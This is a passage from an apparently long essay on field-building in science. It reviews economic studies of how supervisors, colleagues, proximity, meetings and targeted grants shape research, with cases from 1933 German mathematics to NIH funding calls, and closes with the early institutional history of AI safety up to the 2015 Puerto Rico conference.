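| Molecular nanotechnology | Kept a small group going | A large government programme, which paid for other work | Still marginal | Not achieved after 30 years |

Every success in the table had help from outside, so we can't know from these cases what the same grants would have achieved without it. But the cases are evidence that people can deliberately help a field grow. It would otherwise be hard to explain why judges changed their verdicts after Manne's courses, or why Congress's commission turned to a foundation-funded institute for its principles. In both cases we can trace a grant to a person and that person to a result.

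Calculating a success rate requires counting failures, which foundations have seldom published. Open Philanthropy, then called GiveWell Labs, found this problem in a casebook of 100 celebrated foundation projects since 1900, which did not report how many failures had accompanied each foundation's successes. The casebook also implicitly credited a Rockefeller programme of population research with the later slowdown in population growth, which had other and probably stronger causes. Muehlhauser drew on the same casebook when looking for cases, so his study may share some of its optimism.

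The most useful evidence here comes from comparing American doctors with European ones, the donors' first law firms with their second, and Drexler with Seeman. None of these pairs is perfectly matched, but each rules out a possible explanation. The European comparison, for example, shows that new medical technology was not enough on its own to produce bioethics.

A foundation with old enough archives could do better. It could list every new field its staff proposed to the trustees in, say, the 1970s, including those the trustees rejected or dropped after a single grant, and find out how many people were working in each 20 years later. The comparison would overstate the effect of the foundation's funding, since the trustees presumably rejected the less promising proposals, but it would include fields that nobody has written a book about.

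## Experiments and accidents that changed who worked near whom

Nobody can repeat the founding of bioethics without the foundations' money to see what difference it made. But accidents have allowed comparisons that are almost as good, on a smaller scale. A government dismissed professors from some departments and none from others, and asbestos removal gave many laboratories new neighbours. Economists have used these events and a few deliberate experiments to measure how much researchers gain from the people around them.

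To estimate an event's effect, most of these studies measure how the work of the affected researchers changed afterwards, then subtract the change over the same years among similar researchers who were unaffected. This removes anything that affected everyone, such as a general growth in publishing. The estimate is wrong if the two groups were already on different trends, so careful analysts check that the trends were parallel before the event.

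### Mathematics after the dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. The two leading departments, Göttingen and Berlin, lost 10 of 17 and 5 of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost nobody. When the education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing in Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more". Across the country, the dismissed mathematicians were younger than those who stayed, and their recent work had about four times the impact, judging by later citations.

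In *Quality Matters*, the economist Waldinger (2010) used these losses to estimate how much doctoral students gain from good professors. Comparing students across departments can't settle this, because the best students tend to choose the best departments. But the students already at Göttingen in 1933 had not chosen to lose their teachers. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could hardly go on supervising informally. Waldinger used records of all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed their careers, some of them into the 1980s.

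He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932. The table shows his estimates of what happened to students when this measure rose by one standard deviation, a common way to express how much departments differ.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
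| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each gain is a little more than half the average, which is large for students who were already a small elite. But we can't tell from the measure of quality what the good professors did for them. They may have taught better mathematics, suggested better problems or written more persuasive letters of recommendation. Students at Göttingen also lived through the collapse of their department, which could have harmed them even if equally good replacements had arrived. Ten departments, however, went through the upheaval without a decline in quality. Their average rose slightly because the dismissed professors had been less cited than their colleagues.

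For professors who kept their posts, however, Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* found that neither the quality nor the size of their department affected their productivity. The study covered physicists, chemists and mathematicians, and even the loss of very eminent colleagues made no detectable difference. One version of the paper adds that professors depended strongly on good co-authors. That finding is less secure, since it does not appear in every version of the abstract, but it would help explain why departments had no measurable effect. An established physicist could find his most useful colleagues in other cities, whereas a student mostly had to learn from people in his own department.

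The finding of no effect has its own weaknesses. Waldinger's data end in 1938, and good colleagues may take longer than five years to influence each other's work. The professors who stayed may also have inherited assistants, equipment or chances of promotion from those who had gone, which could have hidden a real loss.

Departments as a whole did suffer. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. In the short run, losing 10% of its human capital (its scientists and their abilities) lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its physical capital lowered it by about 0.05. This is consistent with the finding about individual professors, because a department also loses the papers that its missing members would have written. The comparison suggests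 that a funder with a fixed budget should prioritize people over buildings.

### Who enters a subject after a leading scientist dies

A dismissal takes away a colleague's authority as well as their help. The physicist Max Planck thought the loss of authority could matter a great deal, writing that new truths win because their opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that is familiar with them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) tested this idea on the life sciences in America.

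Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 eminent scientists, chosen by funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still doing research, at a median age of 61. The researchers took each article that a deceased scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the death. They then used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to collect all the other articles on the same subject, and treated each set as a subfield. The algorithm doesn't use citations or collaborations, so a subfield can include people who don't know one another. The subfields are small. An article on how yeast forms spores, for example, had only 72 related articles.

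They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, leaving the dead scientists' own papers out of the counts. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield. People who had never written with the scientist published 8.6% more, and the gap kept widening for years.

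These percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. Former co-authors wrote about 11% of the papers, so a subfield with 100 papers a year would lose about two of theirs and gain about eight from other people. That net gain roughly matches the direct estimate for the whole subfield, a rise of 5.2%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Judged by citations, the new articles were better than average. The increase in articles was largest among the most highly cited, and there was none among the least cited. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were usually not beginners. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but they cited more recent research and relied less on the dead scientist's work. Their papers did not generally overturn what people in the subfield already believed.

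Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they expected a challenge to a leading figure to go badly. Entry was largely confined to subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. The eminent scientists could not have produced the whole pattern by rejecting outsiders' grants and papers, because few of them were in a position to do so. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judged grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals.

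An invented example shows how such a group can keep newcomers out without anyone blocking them. A biophysicist has a new way to measure forces inside cells and thinks it could settle an old question about heart muscle. The leading expert on heart muscle has trained, or written papers with, most of the forty people in the subject. The biophysicist would need a year to learn what they know, and her paper would go to reviewers who have all used the same older method and have never heard of her. She guesses she has a one in five chance of publishing it well, compared with one in two in her present subject, so she stays in her present subject. A historian who searched the journals' files for evidence of obstruction would find none, because the biophysicist never submitted a paper. If the expert dies and she raises her estimate to one in two, she may decide the heart muscle question is worth a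 year of study.

Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs of this in the structure of the subfields. Fewer outsiders arrived after the death in subfields where people who shared a co-author had often also written with each other, and in those where a larger share than usual of the articles' references were to work in the same subfield. Fewer also arrived where the scientist's former co-authors sat on NIH panels or wrote many editorials. These differences are all in the same direction, but several are small enough to be due to chance, and tightly knit subfields may differ from loose ones in other ways.

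So the evidence doesn't rule out that newcomers were blocked. The former co-authors on the panels had some power to turn them away. The eminent scientists themselves may also have reviewed many papers anonymously, which a count of editors and panel members would miss.

The evidence also doesn't show that science would benefit if eminent people left sooner, because the newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote more in the dead scientist's subfield and less elsewhere, and nobody knows what their old subjects lost. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a new field may benefit from some gatekeeping, because it lets people build on shared assumptions and methods. Delbrück and his colleagues, for example, agreed to use the same seven phages. The same closeness may become a handicap once a field needs ideas from elsewhere, which is one reason critics worry about insularity in AI safety.

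### New neighbours in Paris

The asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris allows a test of how proximity affects laboratories that kept operating. From 1997 an outside agency moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice. Scientists complained that the agency paid little attention to their needs, but that made the moves useful for studying proximity.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) matched 39,527 publications to the changing locations of laboratories on a small campus, where two laboratories were on average about 170 metres apart. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had been together. All the laboratories had been within reach of one another before the moves, yet only 0.4% of all pairs wrote a paper together in any given year.

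Moving into the same building raised two laboratories' annual chance of writing together by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The increase did not begin until at least two years after the move. There was no sign of it beforehand, as there would have been if laboratories had arranged to move next to partners they already had in mind. The effect is small in absolute terms: if all 383 pairs had moved at once, about six more pairs would have written together each year.

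Pairs that separated did not collaborate significantly less. Catalini infers that proximity mainly helps scientists find one another. If it mainly made working together easier, collaboration should have dropped as soon as they moved apart. But the estimates for separation are too imprecise to rule out a moderate drop, so proximity may have both effects.

Some of the more detailed results are also uncertain. Catalini reports that new neighbours began to collaborate mainly when their earlier work had little in common, judging by keywords and references. This makes sense, since people in the same speciality already meet at conferences and read the same journals. But the estimated effects, 1.8 percentage points for dissimilar pairs and 0.6 for similar ones, have such wide margins of error that the true effects could be equal.

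Proximity also changed the quality of the work. Among pairs that collaborated, those in the same building were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, and they also seem to have written more papers in the bottom quarter. Catalini argues that when working together is easy, people put more effort into their good ideas but also try weaker ones that would not have been worth a trip across campus.

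Laboratories that became neighbours also gradually cited more of the same literature, even in papers they wrote separately, while those that had moved apart had fewer citations in common each year. Joint papers may therefore be too narrow a measure of a research community, since its members also read and build on one another's work. After a move, a pair could keep publishing together but stop learning from each other's separate projects.

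The results for the whole campus are discouraging for anyone planning a shared building, because they suggest that new neighbours partly replace old partners. While a laboratory was away from its original location, the share of its campus co-authors who came from other laboratories in the same building rose by about 1.6 percentage points, but the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by about 3.7 points. Collaboration between laboratories therefore made up a smaller share of the total than before. This comparison is weaker than the one between pairs, because a move disrupts work in many ways.

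### Ninety minutes at Harvard

If finding a partner is the hard part of collaborating, a single meeting might have much of the same effect as a shared building. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested this at Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals in early 2012, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Harvard was offering up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance scans. Applicants had to attend one of three evening meetings, and every application needed at least two people.

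The researchers assigned the 402 participants to twelve rooms, mostly by lottery, with about 30 to 40 people in each. Everyone had a poster that described a medical problem, why it was important and what the project needed. For 45 minutes half the room stood by their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details from all three nights. Participants therefore had much the same written information about one another, and those in the same room had also had a chance to talk.

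Of the pairs in the same room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs in different rooms, an increase of 75%. This was about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital, which is large for an hour and a half of conversation. But the counts are small. Rooms of this size contain about 6,500 possible pairs, so roughly 18 pairs applied together, compared with an expected 10. An application with three people counts as three pairs, so a handful of applications could account for the difference. Whether the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level depends on how significance is calculated.

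The effect at Harvard was especially strong for pairs in the same clinical area, whereas in Paris the clearest increase was between dissimilar laboratories. Timing may explain the difference. The Harvard applicants had about five weeks to find a partner and write a proposal, which favours partners who need little explained to them. In Paris even the first joint papers took at least two years. The Harvard applicants also needed a partner to get the money, so a similar evening with no grant attached might achieve much less.

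Applying for a grant together is also only an early step in collaborating. *Engineering serendipity* followed scientists for six years after a 2012 imaging symposium of this kind, where electronic badges recorded who spoke to whom. Pairs who talked and shared some interests learned from each other and wrote more papers together. But those in the same field cited each other less than other pairs did, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals.

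In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans at the last moment because of Hurricane Isaac. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) studied more than 17,000 academics and found that the cancellation made people who had planned to attend about 16% less likely to write an article with another participant. Because they had already planned to go, the difference can't be due to sociable people choosing to attend conferences. The effect is smaller than Harvard's, as one would expect from a huge meeting where most pairs never speak.

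Gordon Research Conferences are closer to what field-builders usually have in mind. They bring scientists in one speciality together for about a week, often somewhere quiet, much as the Resilience Alliance did on its islands. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, found that attendees were more likely to collaborate with one another afterwards. This is weaker evidence about cause than a lottery or a hurricane provides, because a scientist about to start a new line of work has a good reason to attend a conference on it.

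It is less clear whether people have to meet in person. Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation*, assigned pairs at random to work face to face or by video. The video pairs thought of fewer ideas, but they were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. The exercises were short, such as thinking of new uses for an everyday object, so they don't show how two biologists would do over a year of calls. Still, the result fits what happened in Paris, where established partners could carry on at a distance.

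### Why supervision and first meetings count for more

These results can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Waldinger looked at German professors' total output and found no measurable gain from having good colleagues in their department. Catalini looked only at what pairs of French laboratories did together, and found that they wrote more joint papers when they were in the same building. A scientist who starts a project with a new neighbour has less time for an old one with somebody else, so joint papers between neighbours can rise while the scientist's total output stays the same.

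The life scientists who entered a dead colleague's subfield also changed subjects without publishing more than before. So changes in who works near whom seem to affect what established researchers work on, and with whom, more than how much they produce. That suits a field-builder, who usually wants to change what people work on, but it means that part of the work a young field gains is taken from other fields.

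Doctoral students, by contrast, don't yet have contacts elsewhere, and much of what they need to learn is hard to get from books, as Kaiser found with Feynman diagrams. A good supervisor gives them skills and contacts they can use for forty years. In the growth equation discussed earlier, the effect extends beyond one generation, because students who become professors can train their own students.

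A first meeting, like supervision, gives people something they keep after they part. Once two scientists have discovered that they can help each other, they don't have to discover it again, so most of the benefit of being neighbours may come early. This would fit Pelz and Andrews's finding that research groups tend to become less useful after four or five years. It would also fit Waldinger's findings on professors, who by 1933 had presumably learned what their colleagues could offer.

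This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines evidence from mathematicians in the 1930s, French laboratories after 1997 and Boston doctors in 2012, and these groups differed in much more than how long their members had known one another. For example, a modern biologist who shares an expensive microscope with the next laboratory may depend on her department in ways that a German mathematician did not.

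Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes a study by Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and a co-author of what happened when travel became cheaper. Good scientists in weaker local environments benefited most, starting more novel projects and more projects that combined knowledge from different subfields. A young field often has such people, perhaps one enthusiast at each of thirty universities. If the study is right, a funder could often pay for travel instead of a permanent building. But cheap travel won't give a student a supervisor, and for that a funder may still need to put several good people in one place for years.

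### From joint papers to a new field

All these researchers worked in existing fields. The Harvard doctors already had salaries, hospitals, journals and a well-established technology. Nobody had to persuade a university to create a job in medical imaging or convince a student that the subject had a future. Even if each of the eight or so extra pairs created by the experiment had produced an excellent paper, they would only have added to an existing field.

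In Mullins's scheme, pairs of researchers who talk regularly form only a network. To become a specialty, the network still needs a breakthrough and a training centre, among other things. The experiments on meeting are evidence that an organiser can create more pairs. Waldinger's study of students is evidence on training, but it covers a discipline that had an agreed curriculum and some of the best mathematicians in the world. A field without a curriculum may have nobody who knows how to supervise students.

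The studies are also short compared with the time a field can take to become self-sustaining. The Harvard experiment measured applications after five weeks, and the follow-up of the symposium lasted six years. The eight fields that Snodin and Kinniment judged to have become self-sustaining took a median of 18 years.

The effect of one new connection may also depend on how close a field is to Bettencourt and Kaiser's critical value, at which scattered groups of co-authors join up. Eight new partnerships might connect most of a field that is close to this value, if they happened to link separate groups, but would leave a field well below it in fragments. An experiment that averages over thousands of pairs can't distinguish these cases, so we can't simply scale up its result to a whole community.

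*Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a University of Florida trial designed around whole research communities. The researchers mapped who had published or won grants together there from 2013 to 2015. They identified groups of investigators who worked together or shared collaborators, then matched groups that were similar in productivity, interests and structure but had no projects in common. They chose one group from each match by lottery. In each chosen group, they picked two investigators who had not collaborated for three years and whose partnership would do most to bring the group closer together, and offered them money to work together.

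This design can test whether one well-placed connection helps people who are not part of it, which comparing pairs cannot do. But every group in Florida already had members with jobs and a record of working together. Someone starting a field may first have to find members and then jobs for them.

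## What grants do to the direction of research

The Florida trial offers money to pairs of investigators on condition that they work together. Most research grants instead pay one laboratory for one project, and it is hard to tell how much they add. For established biomedical researchers in the United States, winning an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, probably because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

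A funder that wants to start a field will care more about what researchers study than about how many papers they publish. It can fund work on a chosen topic, or fund promising people and let them pick the topic. It can also fund meetings, networks and joint projects to build ties between researchers. Economists have fairly good evidence on funding topics and people, but very little on funding ties.

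### The price of a new topic

Scientists propose most NIH-funded projects themselves, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Some calls follow requests from Congress. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that others fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and a director of its mental health institute said one purpose was to open up neglected fields. Targeted calls are therefore a small-scale form of field-building.

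Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate what it costs to move a scientist to a different topic. Scientists can see each call and decide whether to apply. Myers used an algorithm to score how similar the call was to each scientist's earlier publications, with extra weight for rare subjects that appeared in both. He then estimated how the decision to apply depended on this similarity (S), the money on offer (P) and the number of competitors a scientist should expect (n). In the simple form that Myers (2024) gives in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, the equation is:

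probability of applying = α + σS + φP + δn

Here σ (sigma) measures how strongly similarity attracts applicants, and φ (phi) measures how strongly money does. If a call is further from a scientist's past work by ΔS, the money must rise by (σ/φ) × ΔS to keep that scientist equally likely to apply, assuming the same expected competition. The equation must include competition because a large sum attracts rivals, who deter other applicants. Without that term, scientists would seem much less interested in money than they are, and the estimated price of a new topic would be too high.

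To move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity, a funder has to offer about four times as much money in expectation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early abstract of Myers's paper, which puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change of direction "a qualitatively small difference". In his example, someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys might naturally go on to test a dengue vaccine in them. A move of one standard deviation would take this person to testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, in monkeys. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), money affected scientists' decisions to apply far less than similarity did.

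These figures give a rough budget for the invented foundation that wants more research on drug-resistant fungi. If quadrupling a grant adds $1 million a year, the ordinary grant must be about $333,000 a year and the quadrupled one about $1.33 million. Suppose the foundation wants 20 established laboratories to move one standard deviation towards its subject for five years, and promises each of them the larger grant without a competition. That would cost about $133 million, enough to give ordinary grants for the same five years to 80 laboratories that already work close to the subject.

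Larger changes in direction cost more. *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a 2019 essay by Myers, estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. Changing direction is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000 and specialists have spent years learning their subject. Preferences probably matter too. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists received and found that companies allowing them to do and publish science offered lower salaries, so some scientists will give up income to work on what interests them.

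But a foundation may not have to pay the average price, because some scientists already want to change subject and need only a little help. Warren Weaver spent much of his time at the Rockefeller Foundation looking for them. Students should also be cheaper to attract, because they have no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation in another subject to lose. Myers studied applicants for the NIH's main research grants, so his estimate doesn't apply to students. Most early users of Feynman diagrams were students or postdocs, which also suggests that fellowships for newcomers are a better way to fill a young field than large grants to attract professors.

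Targeted calls seem to change what winners work on. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. He also found that productive scientists tended to apply, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

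The evidence is less clear on whether the change lasts. In the 2019 essay, Myers wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but his 2024 slides describe the changes of direction as persistent. This matters to field-builders because if scientists go back to their old subjects when the grant ends, a field full of them will look healthy for five years and then lose many members at once.

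Funding for one topic also affects others. In his slides, Myers describes a 2019 study of NIH spending by Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and two colleagues. They used windfalls that some research areas received because of how the agency turns reviewers' scores into rankings. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents from companies, but half of them were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This is good for medicine as a whole, but a funder who wants to build up one field would also be paying for a good deal of progress in others.

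### Stem cells after 2001

The opposite test is to restrict the money for a subject and see who continues working on it. In 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin reported isolating human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into almost any tissue in the body. Obtaining them destroys an embryo, so the work was controversial. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists who wanted to use newer lines had to find other money and keep the work separate from anything the government had paid for.

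*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by tracking papers that cited early discoveries, since research that builds on a discovery usually cites it. It compared the change in the American share of these papers after 2001 with the change in similar areas of biology that the policy did not affect.

American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below the level Furman and colleagues expected. They point out that the federal policy at the time provided the first federal money for this research. The damage therefore came from the conditions attached to the money, when scientists in several other countries could work under looser rules. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, oversimplified the policy when it cited the decline as the result of a ban on federal funding (ITIF 2012).

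Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, after which American research began to catch up. Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite American institutions and Americans with foreign collaborators drove the recovery. Elite universities could raise private money. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard used it to create 17 new cell lines, which they announced in 2004 and gave to other scientists. Foreign partners could offer access to cells and money without the American conditions.

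So the field survived, but with different people in it. A promising young researcher at an ordinary state university had fewer ways around the policy than Melton did, and a count of papers from 2006 would not show whether that person had given up. The case also suggests that one funder's decision matters less once a subject has attracted wide interest. Stem cells offered hope of treating diabetes and Parkinson's disease, and patients' groups were willing to pay for the research, but few young fields have such supporters.

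### Freedom for chosen scientists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American medical charity, chooses biologists and leaves them largely free to decide what to study. It appoints them for several years, and in its first review it is lenient towards projects that have not yet worked. An NIH grant usually pays for a particular project with promised results, and failure counts against renewal.

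*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares changes in the work of 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with changes in the work of 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on NIH funding. It gives more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the investigators before the appointments. After their appointments, the investigators published roughly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. Their papers also covered subjects that were new to them, and more of their papers were cited less than anything they had written before.

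Azoulay and colleagues attribute much of this to the terms of support. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News. Their explanation fits the histories of Bell Labs and ARPA, where researchers did not have to justify each step. Their study is better evidence than those histories because it includes similar people who worked under stricter terms.

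Still, the institute tries to pick scientists who are about to do something important. If it is good at this, they would have improved anyway, and adjusting for their past publications can't fully correct for that. The appointments also brought a lot of money along with freedom, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Fame is a less serious concern, because *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), by Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang, found that becoming a Howard Hughes investigator led to only a small, short-lived increase in citations to papers the scientist had already published.

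A national survey of American professors suggests that the length of a grant may not change much on its own. The professors considered imaginary grants whose size and length varied at random, and said how each would affect their plans. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure (a permanent job), and most of the effects were small. Five years of real security may feel different from an imagined grant. But if the survey is right, a three-year fellowship that leaves a young researcher unemployed at the end will probably not produce much daring work.

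This kind of support is also less suited to drawing scientists into a particular field. Howard Hughes investigators changed direction, but each chose the new direction, and the institute wasn't trying to gather them into one field. A foundation that wants 20 scientists to study resistant fungi can't let them choose their subjects freely. It could instead find the few people already fascinated by the subject and give them long-term support that tolerates failure. That would improve the work of a young field without enlarging it much, at least until those people had trained students.

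### Old work under a new name

A scientist can also respond to a call for proposals by relabelling the research they already do. This was easy to do in nanotechnology. Federal spending under the National Nanotechnology Initiative rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. The programme covered, roughly, research on controlling matter at scales between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Michael Faraday had made gold particles of about that size in the 1850s, and chemists had studied such particles as colloids ever since, so a colloid chemist in 2002 could qualify for the new money with the same experiments as in 1995.

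In *Multidisciplinarity, Interdisciplinarity, and Patterns of Research Collaboration in Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2004), the philosopher Joachim Schummer looked for signs of a real community by examining author affiliations in more than 600 papers published in nanotechnology journals in 2002 and 2003. Physicists, chemists and engineers were not writing papers together unusually often, as would be expected if the nanotechnology label had brought them together. Schummer concluded that the subject consisted mostly of separate disciplines with little in common except the prefix "nano".

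Two or three years may be too short for a label to have much effect. Once colloid chemists and semiconductor physicists attend the same conferences, some may find a use for each other's methods, even if they came for the money. *How Interdisciplinary Is Nanotechnology?* (Porter and Youtie, 2009) found that nanotechnology papers drew on knowledge from many disciplines. But it added that much of modern science does too, so the finding gives little reason to credit the label.

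We can't tell from any of this evidence what share of the growth was relabelling. That would require comparing the same people's instruments, materials and methods, as well as their titles, before and after the money arrived. Myers's estimates have a milder version of this problem. His algorithm relies partly on the words in titles and abstracts, so a scientist who borrows the vocabulary of a funding call will seem to have moved further than they have. It also uses subject terms assigned by the National Library of Medicine, which should limit this error.

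Relabelling can harm the people who started a subject. In *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* (2017), Stine Grodal and Siobhan O'Mahony traced how Drexler's original goal lost its place in nanotechnology as more groups joined and pursued their own aims. A loosely defined call for proposals probably makes this more likely, but getting researchers to change subjects for a narrow one is expensive.

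### A community that one foundation paid for

Grants meant to build ties between researchers are the hardest to assess. Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li note in their review *Scientific Grant Funding* that scholars have studied grants less than prizes or patents. Most of the studies available to them follow individual scientists or the output of a subject, so this research shows little about whether grant recipients start to read and build on one another's work.

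In 2004 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation set out to create a field called the microbiology of the built environment, through a programme that was later evaluated. People in rich countries spend about 90% of their time indoors, but microbiologists had mostly studied soil, oceans and the human body, while the engineers who understood ventilation knew little about microbes. The foundation paid for research that combined the two kinds of expertise, as well as for young researchers, conferences and an online network.

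Dan Hicks, David Coil and colleagues evaluated the result in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community consolidation* (2019). They identified 307 publications that the programme had supported and drew the co-author network of the people who wrote them. For comparison they used 698 authors who had published in the same journals over the same years without belonging to the Sloan-funded collaboration. They looked at four properties of each network:

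- the number of separate groups
- the longest distance between two connected authors
- the share of possible pairs who had written together
- how often two people with a co-author in common had also written with each other

On these measures, the Sloan-funded researchers formed a more consolidated community than the comparison group. Bettencourt and Kaiser had found the same kind of consolidation in successful fields, but here a funder was deliberately paying for it. The main weakness of the result is therefore that the dense network may reflect little more than the joint projects the foundation funded. The comparison authors published in the same journals as the Sloan group but did not share a research topic, so some of them had no reason to work together. Two of the evaluators, Coil and Jonathan Eisen, had also run the online network with Sloan money.

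The programme combined all three kinds of support, so we can't tell how much the conferences and the network contributed beyond the research grants. A funder could find out by giving some small fields meetings and others project grants of the same value, as the Florida researchers did with pairs inside one university.

The most useful evidence would come from what happened after the funding ended. Sloan wound down the programme in the late 2010s, having already begun another on the chemistry of indoor air. In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a research agenda for indoor microbiology that other funders could take up. Hicks and colleagues' data stop at about the time the funding did, so they can't show whether the field could by then replace members who left.

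Then the Covid pandemic made the movement of microbes through buildings an urgent subject. By April 2020 Coil, Eisen and colleagues at the University of Oregon, which had a Sloan-funded centre for the subject, had published advice on reducing transmission indoors. Evidently some of the people and the ties between them were still in place. But the pandemic was a huge outside stimulus, and it came only two or three years after the programme ended, too soon to show whether the field would have lasted without it.

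## How AI safety grew, in people and papers

The outside stimulus for indoor microbiology came after its main funder had left. In AI safety it came while field-builders were still working, so it is harder to tell how much they contributed and how much the stimulus did. The table lists the main steps in AI safety's growth and whether field-builders or outside causes produced them.

| When | What happened | Cause |
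|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | A few small groups began to study the dangers of advanced AI | Builders |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* | Both |
| 2015 | The Puerto Rico conference and the first grant round | Builders |
| 2015–2017 | Open Philanthropy became a major funder | Builders |
| 2016–2021 | AI companies set up safety teams | Both |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Mostly an outside cause |
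| From 2023 | Governments opened AI safety institutes | Both |

### Small groups and a book

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first wanted to build a superhuman AI quickly, but soon decided such a machine might be extremely dangerous, and the institute turned to making one safe. Bostrom, a philosopher, opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, outside the computer science department. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the core of LessWrong, a website where people discussed reasoning and the risks of AI. Some of its members later started the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, had attended those workshops.

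In Mullins's scheme, this was a network. People talked regularly and recruited one another, but they had almost no way to train students. They also had little contact with the researchers building AI systems, most of whom thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about.

*Superintelligence* argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we might not be able to stop it. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book. Bostrom was lucky in his timing, and the book would probably have had far fewer readers in 2004. In 2012 a neural network had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in early 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders openly aimed to build general AI.

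### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The conference took place from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), it had 79 participants, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, paid for it. The organisers kept journalists out and asked people not to repeat one another's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) says these rules were meant to encourage candid discussion. Leading AI researchers from universities and companies could therefore discuss the risks of their own work without being quoted in the press. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom gave a talk on research into making superintelligence safe.

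Musk took part and gave $10 million for research within two weeks. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, announced that most of the money would go to technical work on AI. More than 8,600 people signed an open letter that year supporting research to keep AI beneficial. Within a month, AI safety had gained some of the high-status support, money and contact with recruits that Frickel and Gross expect to help a movement.

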